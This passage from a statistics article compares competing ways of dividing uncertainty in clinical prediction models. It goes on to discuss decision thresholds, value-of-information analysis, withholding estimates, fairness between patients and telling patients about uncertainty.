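The effect on decisions is also similar. Pairs of the earlier models put 3% to 30% of the women on opposite sides of the 10% threshold. The later experiment implies that two random model variants would give conflicting advice to 5% to 10% of women, or 11% to 20% if data and hospital also varied.

The earlier study also measured usefulness more reliably, because it tested the models on 1,211 women with a malignant tumour instead of 49. Net benefit is the number of women with cancer who are referred, minus one ninth of the number referred unnecessarily, divided by the total number of women. Referring everyone had a net benefit of 0.31, and all six models that used CA125 had 0.33 or 0.34. Compared with referring everyone, these models spared a net 21% to 28% of women an unnecessary referral. The neural network and the support vector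 machine both had a net benefit of 0.33 with and without CA125, but without it they gave different referral decisions for almost a third of the women.

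## Borderline cases and rival ways of dividing uncertainty

In the ovarian experiment, Barreñada and colleagues counted three ways of handling a missing CA125 value as data variants. These could equally have counted as model variants, because the analyst chooses between them. The experiment would then have had 99 model variants and two data variants (diameter or volume), with the same 594 scenarios and the same total range. Model uncertainty would probably have looked larger and data uncertainty smaller. How much each source contributes therefore depends partly on how researchers classify the variants, and other authors classify them differently.

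### Other divisions

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, link each kind of epistemic uncertainty to a gap between two predictions. In the example of the blood marker split at its median, a woman at the 49th percentile has a conditional risk of 19.6%, but the best estimate a split model can give her is 11%. A split model fitted to 400 patients might give her 13%. The gap between 13% and 11% belongs to what they call approximation uncertainty, which corresponds to estimation uncertainty in the four-part division. The gap between 11% and 19.6% belongs to model uncertainty in both divisions. Applicability uncertainty has no counterpart, because Hüllermeier and Waegeman hold the predictors, the outcome and the population fixed. They mention drift only as something that could make uncertainty difficult or impossible to assess.

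Gruber and colleagues tie the same two categories to a standard formula. If researchers could repeat a study many times, the expected squared difference between a woman's outcome and her estimate would be

r(1 − r) + variance of the estimate + bias²

where the bias is the gap between the average estimate and her conditional risk r. The first term is aleatoric uncertainty, the variance corresponds to estimation uncertainty, and the bias to model uncertainty. In the split-marker example, more patients shrink only the variance.

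The formula separates estimation uncertainty from everything else, but it doesn't separate the other sources from one another. A hospital that enters bedside readings into a prediction model built on laboratory measurements also gets biased predictions, even if the model has the right shape. Gruber and colleagues count errors in recorded outcomes as a form of model uncertainty, whereas Barreñada and colleagues would call them data uncertainty. Gruber and colleagues show that a model trained on faulty records learns the true risk, plus the probability of a falsely recorded case, minus the probability of a missed one. In the delirium example, that is 30% + 0% − 20% = 10%.

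Bias also differs from what the ovarian experiment measured, because models can agree closely on a wrong estimate.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, list five sources of uncertainty. Two of them, the choice of training sample and the randomness of the training procedure, make up estimation uncertainty. Approximation error and estimation bias make up model uncertainty. The last, distributional uncertainty, arises when the patients a model is used on differ from those it was trained on.

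Estimation bias is hard to place in the four-part division. It comes from training on finite data and from techniques that restrain a model, such as the penalties in lasso and ridge regression. Suppose a method pulls the rate in each group of patients towards the overall rate of 30%, as though the group included 100 extra patients at that rate. In a group with a true risk of 12%, 100 real patients then give an average estimate of (12 + 30)/200 = 21%. Estimates from repeated samples would scatter by only about 1.6 points around 21%, so comparing them would not reveal the error, and an interval based on that scatter would be narrow and would miss the true risk. With 10,000 patients, the average estimate is 12.2%. The error results from a modelling choice, but it shrinks with more patients, as estimation uncertainty does.

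Jiménez and colleagues argue that popular ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty leave out both kinds of bias and part of the variance. They simulated data with little noise in one region, where the true curve was hard to learn, and trained ten neural networks that differed only in their random seeds. In that region the networks made the same systematic error and disagreed very little, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low. The estimate of random noise was too high because it included the error. Jiménez and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of 20 fresh samples, and these 200 networks varied more than the original ten. They advise developers of safety-critical systems to treat estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds.

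Physicists have an older pair of terms, statistical and systematic uncertainty. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) define statistical uncertainty as the part that falls as data accumulate, and systematic uncertainty as the part that persists even with infinite data unless somebody corrects the underlying assumptions. They treat this distinction as separate from the one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which gives four combinations. One combination is empty, because no uncertainty is both statistical and aleatoric. More patients make an estimate of a 12% rate more precise, but this reduces epistemic uncertainty, because it improves knowledge of the rate.

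Physicists' distinction between statistical and systematic uncertainty comes closest to the one between estimation uncertainty and the floor that remains however large the sample. It is coarser than the division into estimation, model, data and applicability uncertainty, because a badly chosen curve, a miscalibrated device and an unfamiliar population all count as systematic.

| Barreñada and colleagues | Hüllermeier and Waegeman | Gruber and colleagues | Jiménez and colleagues | Haußmann and colleagues |
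|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation | Approximation uncertainty | Estimation uncertainty (variance) | Data and procedural uncertainty | Data and training variability (statistical) |
| Model | Model uncertainty, with predictors fixed | Model uncertainty (bias) | Approximation error and estimation bias | Model bias (systematic) |
| Data | Held fixed | Data uncertainty, partly model uncertainty | Distributional uncertainty | Domain shift (systematic) |
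| Population | Held fixed | Data uncertainty | Distributional uncertainty | Domain shift (systematic) |

### One name, several meanings

"Approximation" is the most confusing word in the table because its two uses fall on opposite sides of the main distinction between sources, which is whether they shrink with sample size. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use "approximation uncertainty" for the effect of a finite sample, whereas "approximation error" in learning theory is the gap between the truth and the best model in the chosen class, which remains however large the sample is. Gruber and colleagues avoid "approximation uncertainty" for this reason, while Barreñada and colleagues use it in their results as a synonym for estimation uncertainty.

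"Model uncertainty" and "data uncertainty" have at least three meanings each.

| Term | Used by | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | Barreñada and colleagues | Choice of model class, predictors and tuning |
| Model uncertainty | Riley and colleagues | Uncertainty about the coefficients of one model |
| Model uncertainty | Haußmann and colleagues | All epistemic uncertainty |
| Data uncertainty | Barreñada and colleagues | Differences in definitions, measurement and missing values |
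| Data uncertainty | Jiménez and colleagues | Differences between random training samples |
| Data uncertainty | Haußmann and colleagues | Aleatoric uncertainty |

"Model uncertainty" is ambiguous partly because "model" can mean a whole class, such as all logistic regressions, or one fitted equation. Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn that someone who has the fitted equation in mind will misread the term as uncertainty about the equation's coefficients. Riley and colleagues use it in that sense in their 2025 BMJ article, where they recommend accounting for model uncertainty by averaging a patient's estimates over, for example, many bootstrap versions of a model. A reader who knows the term from Barreñada and colleagues might think that this involves comparing different methods.

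Riley and colleagues also use "epistemic (reducible) uncertainty" for the effect of sampling variability alone. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, finds that machine learning researchers use the term similarly, usually to mean uncertainty in a model's parameters after training. For a logistic regression trained on 10,000 patients in the ovarian experiment, epistemic uncertainty would be 0.04 on this usage and 0.39 on the broader one. An article that reports an interval for epistemic uncertainty needs to specify what its developers varied to get it.

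### Cases that fit several categories

Missing values involve two different people. The hospital's staff determine which values are missing and why, and the analyst decides what to do about the gaps. Gruber and colleagues give a formula for an analyst who simply drops every incomplete record. For patients with the same predictor values, the model learns

r × (share of patients with the outcome whose records are complete) / (share of all patients whose records are complete)

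Suppose 12% of such patients have a malignant tumour, and the records are complete for 90% of these patients and 60% of the others. Then 63.6% of all records are complete, and a model fitted only to those records learns a risk of 12% × 0.9/0.636 = 17%, however many patients there are. The error requires both the hospital's gaps and the analyst's decision to drop incomplete records, so neither category describes it fully. There is a practical reason to list it under data, as Barreñada and colleagues do. Their remedies include prospective studies and money for proper data collection, and an analyst with complete records would have none to drop.

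Uncertainty from an unmeasured predictor can count as aleatoric or epistemic, depending on whether the doctor could measure that predictor. In the earlier example, women with the patient's six values had an average risk of 12%. The risk was 48% for the tenth who carried a faulty BRCA1 gene and 8% for the rest. With the six predictors alone, the aleatoric term is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. Gruber and colleagues show that this term splits into the average aleatoric term once the gene is known, which is 0.0912, and the average squared error from not knowing it, which is 0.0144. If the doctor could order a test for the gene, about 14% of the original aleatoric term would therefore count as epistemic.

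A test can raise aleatoric uncertainty for an individual even though it lowers it on average. A carrier's aleatoric term is 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.25, more than twice its value before the test, so her diagnosis is harder to predict even though she has learned something important.

Adding the predictor also makes estimation harder, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, so it adds some estimation uncertainty while reducing aleatoric uncertainty.

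The same gene can appear in two more categories. Leaving it out is a choice of predictors, which Barreñada and colleagues count as model uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's definition of model uncertainty excludes it, because they compare models that use the same predictors. If carriers are three times as common in another hospital, the 12% becomes 20% there, which is population uncertainty. The gene can belong to several categories because they concern different questions: what the doctors can know now, what the developers could have included, and where the model will work. But adding up the categories as if they were separate amounts would count the gene more than once.

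Random seeds have no obvious place in the four-part division. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, treat them as a separate source, procedural variability, alongside data variability and model uncertainty. If a developer trains a network m times on the same patients and averages the estimates, the variance of the result is

variance from the sample + (variance from the seed)/m

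In the simulated study with 5,000 people, seeds accounted for about a third of the larger network's variance, so averaging ten networks would narrow its range about as much as adding 50% more patients. Jiménez and colleagues put seeds under estimation uncertainty but note that their effect remains even with infinite data. This classification breaks the rule that estimation uncertainty vanishes as n grows, so keeping the rule requires treating seeds as a separate source.

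Barreñada and colleagues treat researchers as a source of uncertainty that overlaps with all the others. Once the sample, method, measurements and population are fixed, who the researcher is makes no further difference to the estimate, so a fifth category for researchers would count the same variation twice.

The combined effect of several choices depends on whether researchers tend to make them together. Suppose each of two choices raises or lowers a woman's estimate by four points, with equal probability. If the choices are independent, the standard deviation of her estimate is 5.7 points. If researchers who make one choice that raises the estimate always make the other too, because they learned both from the same textbook, the standard deviation is 8 points. The ovarian experiment combined every option with every other option equally often, so it could not show whether real researchers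 tend to make certain choices together.

### Can a single study measure more than estimation uncertainty?

Barreñada and colleagues write that estimation uncertainty can be quantified, while the other sources are mostly invisible and hardly quantifiable. Stated as strongly as possible, the argument is this:

1. To measure how an estimate varies with something, researchers need to observe that thing varying, or know how it varies.
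2. A study has many patients, so researchers can work out how much the estimate would vary with another sample, by a formula or a bootstrap.
3. A typical study has one modelling method, one measurement protocol and one population.
4. Therefore, a typical study can measure estimation uncertainty and nothing else.

The conclusion follows, but the third premise describes a real constraint for only some sources of uncertainty. Researchers can't go back and use another manufacturer's test on patients whose CA125 one laboratory measured ten years ago, and data from Leuven alone can't show how patients in Rome differ. But a researcher can fit 33 kinds of model to a single dataset. Model uncertainty is invisible in most studies because researchers publish only one model, even though their data would let them build more.

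Studies can also relax the premise for the other sources of uncertainty by including many hospitals or measuring some patients in two ways. Barreñada and colleagues quantified all the sources in their own experiment, so the strong version of the argument can't be right. Their wording, "mostly" and "hardly", allows for this.

A defender of the argument can reply that these numbers mean something different from a confidence interval. A confidence interval relies on patients being drawn at random from a population, which determines how often each possible sample occurs. No comparable process draws modelling methods. The toy models based on age and on CA125 gave the same woman risks of 18% and 8%. If both models get equal weight, the standard deviation of her estimate is 5 points. If the model based on age gets a weight of nine tenths, perhaps because most hospitals use it, the standard deviation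 is 3 points, and neither weighting is wrong. The floor of 0.39 depends in the same way on the mix of methods in the experiment.

The list of options is also incomplete, and the measured spread leaves out any choice that nobody tried. Hüllermeier and Waegeman think a full treatment would have to express uncertainty about which of a set of candidate model classes is the right one, which they don't consider feasible in practice. Somebody would still have to choose the candidate classes.

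This reply is convincing for modelling choices but weaker for hospitals. Hospitals exist independently of the analyst, and researchers could in principle draw them at random from a national register, which would supply the missing distribution. Multicentre studies usually include only the hospitals that agree to take part. Future years are harder because nobody can sample them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare the problem to estimating a coin's bias when somebody may swap the coin between tosses. The tosses so far give an interval for the old coin's bias, but no calculation based on them can account for the new coin's bias.

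Estimation uncertainty also depends on assumptions. Riley and colleagues warn that intervals may be unreliable if the dataset does not represent the patients on whom doctors will use the model. But estimation uncertainty differs from the other kinds because statisticians agree on how to describe sampling variation, given a random sample.

Jiménez and colleagues similarly argue that a complete measure of epistemic uncertainty is unattainable, because measuring bias requires the true risks, which nobody has. This holds for an individual woman with a rare combination of values, but it is too pessimistic for groups. For example, counting the outcomes of 1,000 older women with a low CA125 would show that both toy models are biased for them. Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking bias separately, using data held out of training or expert knowledge.

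### What does "reducible" mean?

Many authors define epistemic uncertainty as reducible uncertainty. If that means reducible by adding patients of the same kind, most of the floor in the ovarian experiment would not be epistemic. It can't be aleatoric either, because it is uncertainty about a woman's conditional risk, not about whether she has cancer given that risk.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the problem is general, using an abstract example with two regions. The regions can be illustrated as two hospitals. In hospital A, half the patients relapse, purely by chance. In hospital B, every patient relapses if the local strain of an infection resists the standard drug, and none do otherwise. The strain is equally likely to be resistant or not, and all the training data come from hospital A.

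A patient in hospital B then has an estimated risk of 50%. A million more records from A would leave it at 50%, because they contain no information about the strain in B, but observing one patient from B would identify the strain. Under the measure most common in machine learning, all the uncertainty about this patient is epistemic, because somebody who knew the strain would have none. But if epistemic uncertainty is defined as the part that shrinks with more training data, none of this uncertainty is epistemic. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both the measure and this definition.

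Young therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds: aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce, and uncertainty that only data from a different source can reduce. The boundary between the last two is gradual. If one in 1,000 patients in the population sampled for training comes from hospital B, the chance that a sample includes none of them is 90% with 100 patients, 37% with 1,000 and 0.005% with 10,000. A larger sample helps here only because it is more likely to include a patient from hospital B.

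If we defend the old definition by letting "reducible" mean reducible by any information at all, almost nothing about a diagnosis is aleatoric. The tumour is already benign or malignant, and a pathologist who examines it after surgery will remove the uncertainty. Haußmann and colleagues make a related distinction between radioactive decay, which is random by the laws of quantum mechanics, and a die roll, which is unpredictable only to somebody who lacks the physical details; an existing tumour is more like the die roll.

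A definition based on reducibility thus has to specify what stays fixed, and authors disagree about that too. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of fitting a straight line to curved data. Some theorists hold the class of models fixed and call the remaining misfit aleatoric, because no amount of data will remove it. Others call it epistemic, because fitting a curve would remove it. The 8.6-point gap in the split-marker example would likewise be aleatoric or epistemic depending on what is held fixed. Kirchhof and colleagues also describe a view from engineering, in which practitioners use the two words only to tell colleagues which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

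It is clearer to define epistemic uncertainty by what is unknown than by what would reduce it. For a fixed set of predictors, Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome among patients who share the same predictor values, and they count all other uncertainty as epistemic. Reducing most sources of epistemic uncertainty takes something other than more patients of the same kind.

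*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and recommends abandoning the two-way split. It proposes starting from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong, then calculating how much a specified way of collecting data would reduce the expected loss. The 58-year-old woman's doctors might compare collecting data on 1,000 more patients from Leuven with collecting data on 200 from their own hospital. The calculation requires a guess at the unknown process that will generate the new data, so the result is only as reliable as that guess.

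## Uncertainty in clinical decisions and in planning new studies

The 58-year-old woman's doctors must decide now whether to refer her. They have an estimate of 12%, a threshold of 10% and perhaps an interval from 7% to 20%. According to a long-standing argument from decision theory, the interval should make no difference to their choice.

### Why only the average risk counts

The argument starts from how doctors justify a threshold. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, describe the standard model, which Pauker and Kassirer devised. Let B be the benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease and H its harm to a patient who doesn't. For a patient with risk r, treatment changes the expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) by

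r × B − (1 − r) × H

This is zero when r = 1/(1 + B/H), so if B is nine times H, the threshold is 10%.

The expression is linear in r, so uncertainty about r does not change the expected gain if the mean risk stays the same. With H = 1 and B = 9, referral gains 9 × 0.12 − 0.88 = 0.20 if the woman's risk is exactly 12%. If her risk is equally likely to be 2% or 22%, referral loses 0.80 in one case and gains 1.20 in the other, and the average is again 0.20. Her doctors should refer her either way.

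Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the point in *Decision curve analysis* (2023) with a statistician who has to catch a train. One bus reaches the station on time on 70% of trips and another on 67%, a difference nowhere near statistically significant. The statistician should still take the first bus, because waiting for more data would mean missing the train. The health economist Karl Claxton applied this reasoning to health technologies in *The irrelevance of inference* (1999). In their 2021 textbook on medical risk prediction, Gerds and Kattan also see limited use for intervals around predicted risks, but mainly because of problems with interpretation.

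The argument assumes that the average risk is right. The derivation in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) requires calibrated estimates, and averaging would not correct the delirium model, which learned a risk of 10% from records that missed two-thirds of the cases.

It also assumes that utility is linear in risk. One open question listed in Steyerberg's 2026 lecture is whether uncertainty about the risk changes the best decision, perhaps because the loss function is asymmetric. Asymmetry alone would not make uncertainty matter, since the 10% threshold already weights a missed cancer nine times as heavily as an unnecessary referral. Uncertainty would matter to a patient who dislikes not knowing her risk, as well as disliking cancer and needless surgery.

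### When the average moves

Riley and colleagues reply that ignoring uncertainty can produce the wrong average. They describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 5% or more. A logistic regression estimates his risk at 5.1%, which favours a biopsy, but the mean of his bootstrap estimates is 4.7%, which is below his threshold.

The argument holds after this correction, because the decision still depends only on a mean. The stakes are also small, because a small shift in the mean can only flip a decision that was already close. At a mean risk of 4.7%, unneeded biopsies do about as much harm as missing one cancer per 300 such men.

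The direction of the shift is also questionable. For risks below 50%, the logistic curve bends upwards, so a symmetric spread in the log-odds would raise the mean above 5.1%. The mean fell because the bootstrap estimates were centred lower, with a median of 4.3%. Riley and colleagues treat these estimates as the plausible values of the man's risk. The usual bootstrap bias correction would instead raise the estimate to 5.5%, on the assumption that the gap between the bootstrap estimates and 5.1% means the fitted model underestimates risk.

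### When there is no single average

Calculating a mean risk requires a probability for each possible risk, which is often unavailable when the choice is between models or populations. For older women with a low CA125, the toy model based on age gave a risk of 18%, and the one based on CA125 gave 8%. With equal weights, the average is 13%, and the doctors should refer these women. With a weight of 0.9 on the CA125 model, the average is 9%, and they should not.

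A defender of the argument can answer that the doctors have to choose anyway, and that every choice implies a weight. Not referring these women makes sense only if the age model should get a weight below one fifth. This is a useful way to examine a decision, but two competent doctors may disagree about the weight, and the data used to build the models won't resolve the disagreement.

The alternative is to keep the whole set of possible distributions and choose among actions with a decision rule. A doctor who wants to limit the worst possible regret would refer, because the loss from failing to refer a woman whose risk is 18% is four times the loss from referring one whose risk is 8%, but a doctor who refers only when every plausible risk exceeds the threshold would not. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) extends the valuation of new evidence to such sets, where the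 value depends on the decision rule.

### What better information is worth

An interval may not affect today's choice, but it helps show whether to collect more evidence. Value of information analysis puts a number on this, usually in units of net benefit, the measure that Ledger and colleagues used to compare ovarian tumour models. At a threshold z, its general form, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, is

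net benefit = (proportion treated who have the disease) − (proportion treated who don't) × z/(1 − z)

Treating nobody scores 0. Treating everybody in a group with risk r scores (r − z)/(1 − z).

Suppose the treatment threshold is 10% and a group's risk is equally likely to be 5% or 13%. The mean risk is 9%, so doctors should not treat. Learning that the risk was 5% would not change this decision. If they learned that it was 13%, they would treat, and net benefit would rise by 0.03/0.9 = 0.033. The expected gain from learning the true risk, called the expected value of perfect information, is therefore 0.5 × 0.033, or about 0.017. That is equivalent to treating 17 more people with the disease per 1,000 patients, with no extra unnecessary treatment.

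The width of the interval does not determine the value of learning the true risk. If the risk were equally likely to be 30% or 60%, the doctors would treat in both cases, so learning which was right would not help with this decision.

Real studies give imperfect information. If researchers follow 50 such patients, the doctors should start treating if at least five have the outcome. At least five will have it about 80% of the time if the risk is 13%, and 10% of the time if the risk is 5%, a level at which treatment does harm. Subtracting the harm from the gain gives an expected value of 0.010.

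| Patients in the new study | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004 |
| 50 | 0.010 |
| 200 | 0.016 |
| Unlimited | 0.017 |

To choose a sample size, *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) multiplies the study's value per patient by the number of future patients the decision affects, then subtracts the study's cost in the same units. With 10,000 future patients, increasing the sample size from 50 to 200 would be worth about as much as treating 54 more people with the disease.

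Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2021), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, applied the idea to a whole model. They fitted a lasso to 1,000 GUSTO-I patients, with a 2% risk of death as the threshold for more aggressive treatment. They then built 1,000 bootstrap models, treated each as the correct one, and calculated how much less benefit the original model gave. Treating everybody had a net benefit of 0.0478, the original model 0.0484 and the correct model 0.0489.

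Perfect information was therefore worth 0.0005, or one more correctly treated patient in 2,000. This is small, but nearly as large as the model's advantage over treating everybody. With all 40,830 patients, the value fell below 0.00001.

As the sample grows, the value of extra patients falls faster than interval width. An error in a patient's estimated risk matters only if the estimate and the true risk lie on opposite sides of the threshold. Halving the typical error roughly halves both the number of such patients and the average loss for each, so the total loss falls to about a quarter. The total loss is therefore roughly proportional to 1/n, while interval width is proportional to 1/√n. With 41 times as many patients, 0.0005 should fall to about 0.00001, close to what Sadatsafavi and colleagues found.

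Vickers and colleagues use the same framework to warn against waiting for statistical significance. In their hypothetical study of 600 men, using a model at a 10% threshold spares 9 in every 100 men a prostate biopsy, after allowing for missed cancers. The confidence interval for the model's advantage over biopsying everyone just includes zero. At a threshold of 7.5%, a significant result would take about 12,000 men, and at 5% even 250,000 would probably not be enough. They would use the model now, but would collect more data if the interval included substantial harm.

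Sadatsafavi and colleagues treat the decision to use a model as separate from the decision to study it further only if decision-makers are neutral about risk and can abandon the model without cost. A hospital cannot easily go back once it has built a model into its records system and rewritten its guidelines, so it has a reason to resolve serious uncertainty before doing so.

### More patients, more hospitals or better measurement

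A funder can compare studies by how much uncertainty each would remove. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 9% risk and the treatment threshold is 10%. Estimation uncertainty has a standard deviation of one percentage point. Uncertainty about the relation between the hospital's device and the laboratory test has a standard deviation of two points, and uncertainty about how this hospital differs from others has a standard deviation of three. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes normal distributions. The last column gives the value of removing each source of uncertainty, expressed as the equivalent number of extra people with the disease whom doctors would treat.

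| Source removed | How | Standard deviation | Value per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation | Many more patients from the original hospital | 1 point | 9 |
| Measurement | Device and laboratory readings from the same people | 2 points | 44 |
| Population | Patients from the hospital that will use the model | 3 points | 85 |
| All three | All of the above | 3.7 points | 116 |

The funder should pay for local patients first, unless they cost about twice as much as the measurement study. More patients from the original hospital are worth very little. If the estimated risk were 4% instead of 9%, removing all three sources of uncertainty would be worth only about 10 per 10,000, because the true risk would rarely exceed the threshold.

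A bootstrap of the original data can produce only the first row of this table. A funder who relied on it would conclude that further research was hardly worthwhile, although resolving all the uncertainty would be worth more than ten times as much. *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development* (Safari, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2024) calculates the value of an extra training sample of a given size, but assumes that the new patients come from the same population as the old ones.

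Sadatsafavi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure excludes systematic differences between the training and target populations, and they suggest some extensions. For example, if developers left out a strong predictor because it is hard to measure, the bootstrap models can include it, and the result then covers the loss from leaving it out. For population uncertainty, the funder needs data from many hospitals even to fill in the three points in the table.

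*Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) is about deciding whether to use a finished model in a new population. The alternatives are treating everybody and treating nobody, and which of the three strategies is best depends on the true state of the world. The value of perfect information is the average net benefit of always picking the best strategy, minus the average net benefit of the strategy that looks best now. The calculation uses data from the new population, so it reflects differences in patients and measurements that the development data can't show.

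Value of information has a longer history in other parts of health policy. REF's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, a case study for the UK's assessment of university research, describes work by Claxton and colleagues at York on setting research priorities in Britain and the United States. Vickers and colleagues note that few researchers use value of information for prediction models, partly because it is complex. They suggest a simpler figure, the probability that the model is better than the alternatives.

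### Withholding an estimate

Some researchers propose that a model should give no estimate when the uncertainty is too great. Barreñada and colleagues suggest, as a starting point, requiring an effective sample size of at least 10 similar patients. Steyerberg's lecture gives the same figure, followed by a question mark.

An effective sample size of ten is a low threshold, since for a patient with an estimated risk of 12% it corresponds to a 95% interval from about 2% to 48%. Even so, the rule would distinguish between models that perform equally well for the group. In the GUSTO-I comparison by Thomassen and colleagues, the lowest effective sample size from logistic regression was 12, so every patient would have received an estimate. With the random forest, half of the patients had values between 3 and 6, and most patients would have received no estimate.

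The rule also ignores the threshold. It would withhold an estimate of 60% with an effective sample size of 8, even though the whole interval, from about 27% to 86%, is well above a 10% threshold. Riley and colleagues suggest looking at how much of a patient's uncertainty distribution lies on each side of the threshold, and treating a split such as 60% to 40% as a possible reason to get more information. They cite a study by Fanconi and colleagues, who predicted which cancer patients would need acute care after starting chemotherapy and recommended getting more information for patients whose interval included the 20% threshold.

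Neither rule detects model, data or population uncertainty, which accounted for nearly all of the spread in the ovarian experiment when the sample size was 10,000 patients. A high effective sample size is therefore only weak evidence that a prediction is reliable, though a low one is still a reason to distrust it.

Withholding an estimate does not postpone the decision. ePrognosis' *Communication Skills*, guidance for clinicians from the University of California, San Francisco, points out that uncertainty does not absolve a clinician from deciding. Withholding helps if the doctor can order another test or can judge such patients better than the model does. Fanconi and colleagues found more uncertainty in their predictions for Black patients than for other groups, so a strict rule against giving uncertain estimates would deny them estimates more often. That is better than giving them unreliable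 numbers without warning, but the remedy is to recruit more Black patients.

### Equal benefit for different people

A model can improve outcomes for a population even if its estimates for individuals are unstable. In the toy example, at a 10% threshold, the age model refers the 500 older women and the CA125 model refers the 500 women with a high CA125. Each model finds 90 of the 130 cancers and refers 410 women unnecessarily, for a net benefit of 0.044, compared with 0.033 for referring all 1,000 women. Either model is therefore better than referring everyone, but the two models give opposite advice to half of the women.

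This also happens with real models. Stern (2012) describes a study in which Lemeshow and colleagues compared three methods of predicting death among intensive care patients. The methods had similar calibration and ranked patients about equally well, but their estimates for the same individuals disagreed to an extent that Stern calls astounding.

Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model's benefit to the population is enough to justify using it, and that we may have to accept that an equally useful model would select different people for treatment. This argument is strongest when resources are limited. If the hospital can refer only 500 of the 1,000 women, it should refer the 250 older women with a high CA125, whose risk is 24%. The other 250 places can go to older women with a low CA125 or to younger women with a high one. Both groups have a risk of 12%, so the hospital would expect to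 find the same number of cancers either way. Rejecting the model because this choice is arbitrary would leave the hospital with a worse policy.

One good objection is that disagreement between models may show that the hospital could do better. Without a limit on places, it should refer both disputed groups, because their 12% risk is above the threshold. It would do this if it used a model with both predictors, and the net benefit would be 0.050. With either toy model, it wrongly turns away 250 women whom it would refer with the other.

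The second objection is that a fixed model is unfair when two groups have equal claims, because it always favours the same people, whereas a lottery gives everybody the same chance. If many hospitals buy the same software, a younger woman with a high CA125 will miss out at all of them. Models can have equal net benefit despite this unfairness, because net benefit adds up outcomes regardless of who receives them. A hospital can answer the first objection by comparing several models and investigating the patients on whom they disagree, but the second requires a judgment about fairness that better estimates can't provide.

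### Telling patients about uncertainty

Clinical prediction tools differ in whether they report uncertainty. For a hypothetical 54-year-old with a brain injury, the web tool for the CRASH model gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability, with an interval of 48% to 69%. IMPACT, another model for brain injuries, gives only a single figure.

The patient groups that Riley and colleagues consulted for their 2025 article generally wanted to know the uncertainty in their own predictions. One member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant saying that a patient had a 70% chance of survival and wondered how reliable that figure was. This member called it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware of uncertainty, but accepted that some would not want the details. People who join such groups may be more interested in statistics than most patients, so their views don't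 settle what doctors should do by default. Riley and colleagues recommend always quantifying a model's uncertainty, but they don't recommend that doctors always discuss it with patients.

Engelhardt, Pieterse and colleagues, in *Disclosing the Uncertainty Associated with Prognostic Estimates in Breast Cancer*, studied how oncologists discuss uncertainty with patients. According to *Disclosure of uncertainty in clinical practice and patients' perceptions thereof*, a version of the study in a Leiden thesis, the oncologists conveyed uncertainty in only half of the consultations. They mostly talked about aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that most patients also noticed and seemed comfortable discussing. A patient may therefore hear that nobody can know whether her cancer will return, but not that the 12% estimate is itself uncertain.

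Evidence on how telling patients about uncertainty affects them is mixed. In their 2023 paper on effective sample size, Thomassen and colleagues cite research suggesting that confidence intervals have little effect on how patients perceive their risk. *A scoping review of practice recommendations for clinicians' communication of uncertainty* reports contradictory findings on patient satisfaction. Satisfaction fell particularly when doctors expressed uncertainty without helping patients to manage it. In one study, saying "I don't know" lowered patients' confidence, while consulting a book or a colleague did no harm or even increased their trust.

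Thomassen and colleagues proposed in 2025 that doctors tell patients an estimate "is effectively based on X people" with similar characteristics. They hope this will prompt questions such as whether any of those people were women. The wording is easier to understand than an interval but, like the abstention rule, it doesn't show that another model or hospital might have given a quite different figure. A patient who hears that her estimate rests on 2,500 similar people will probably take it as very reliable. Thomassen and colleagues leave the wording's effect on patients to future research, and Steyerberg's 2026 lecture still lists the choice between intervals and effective sample sizes as an open question.
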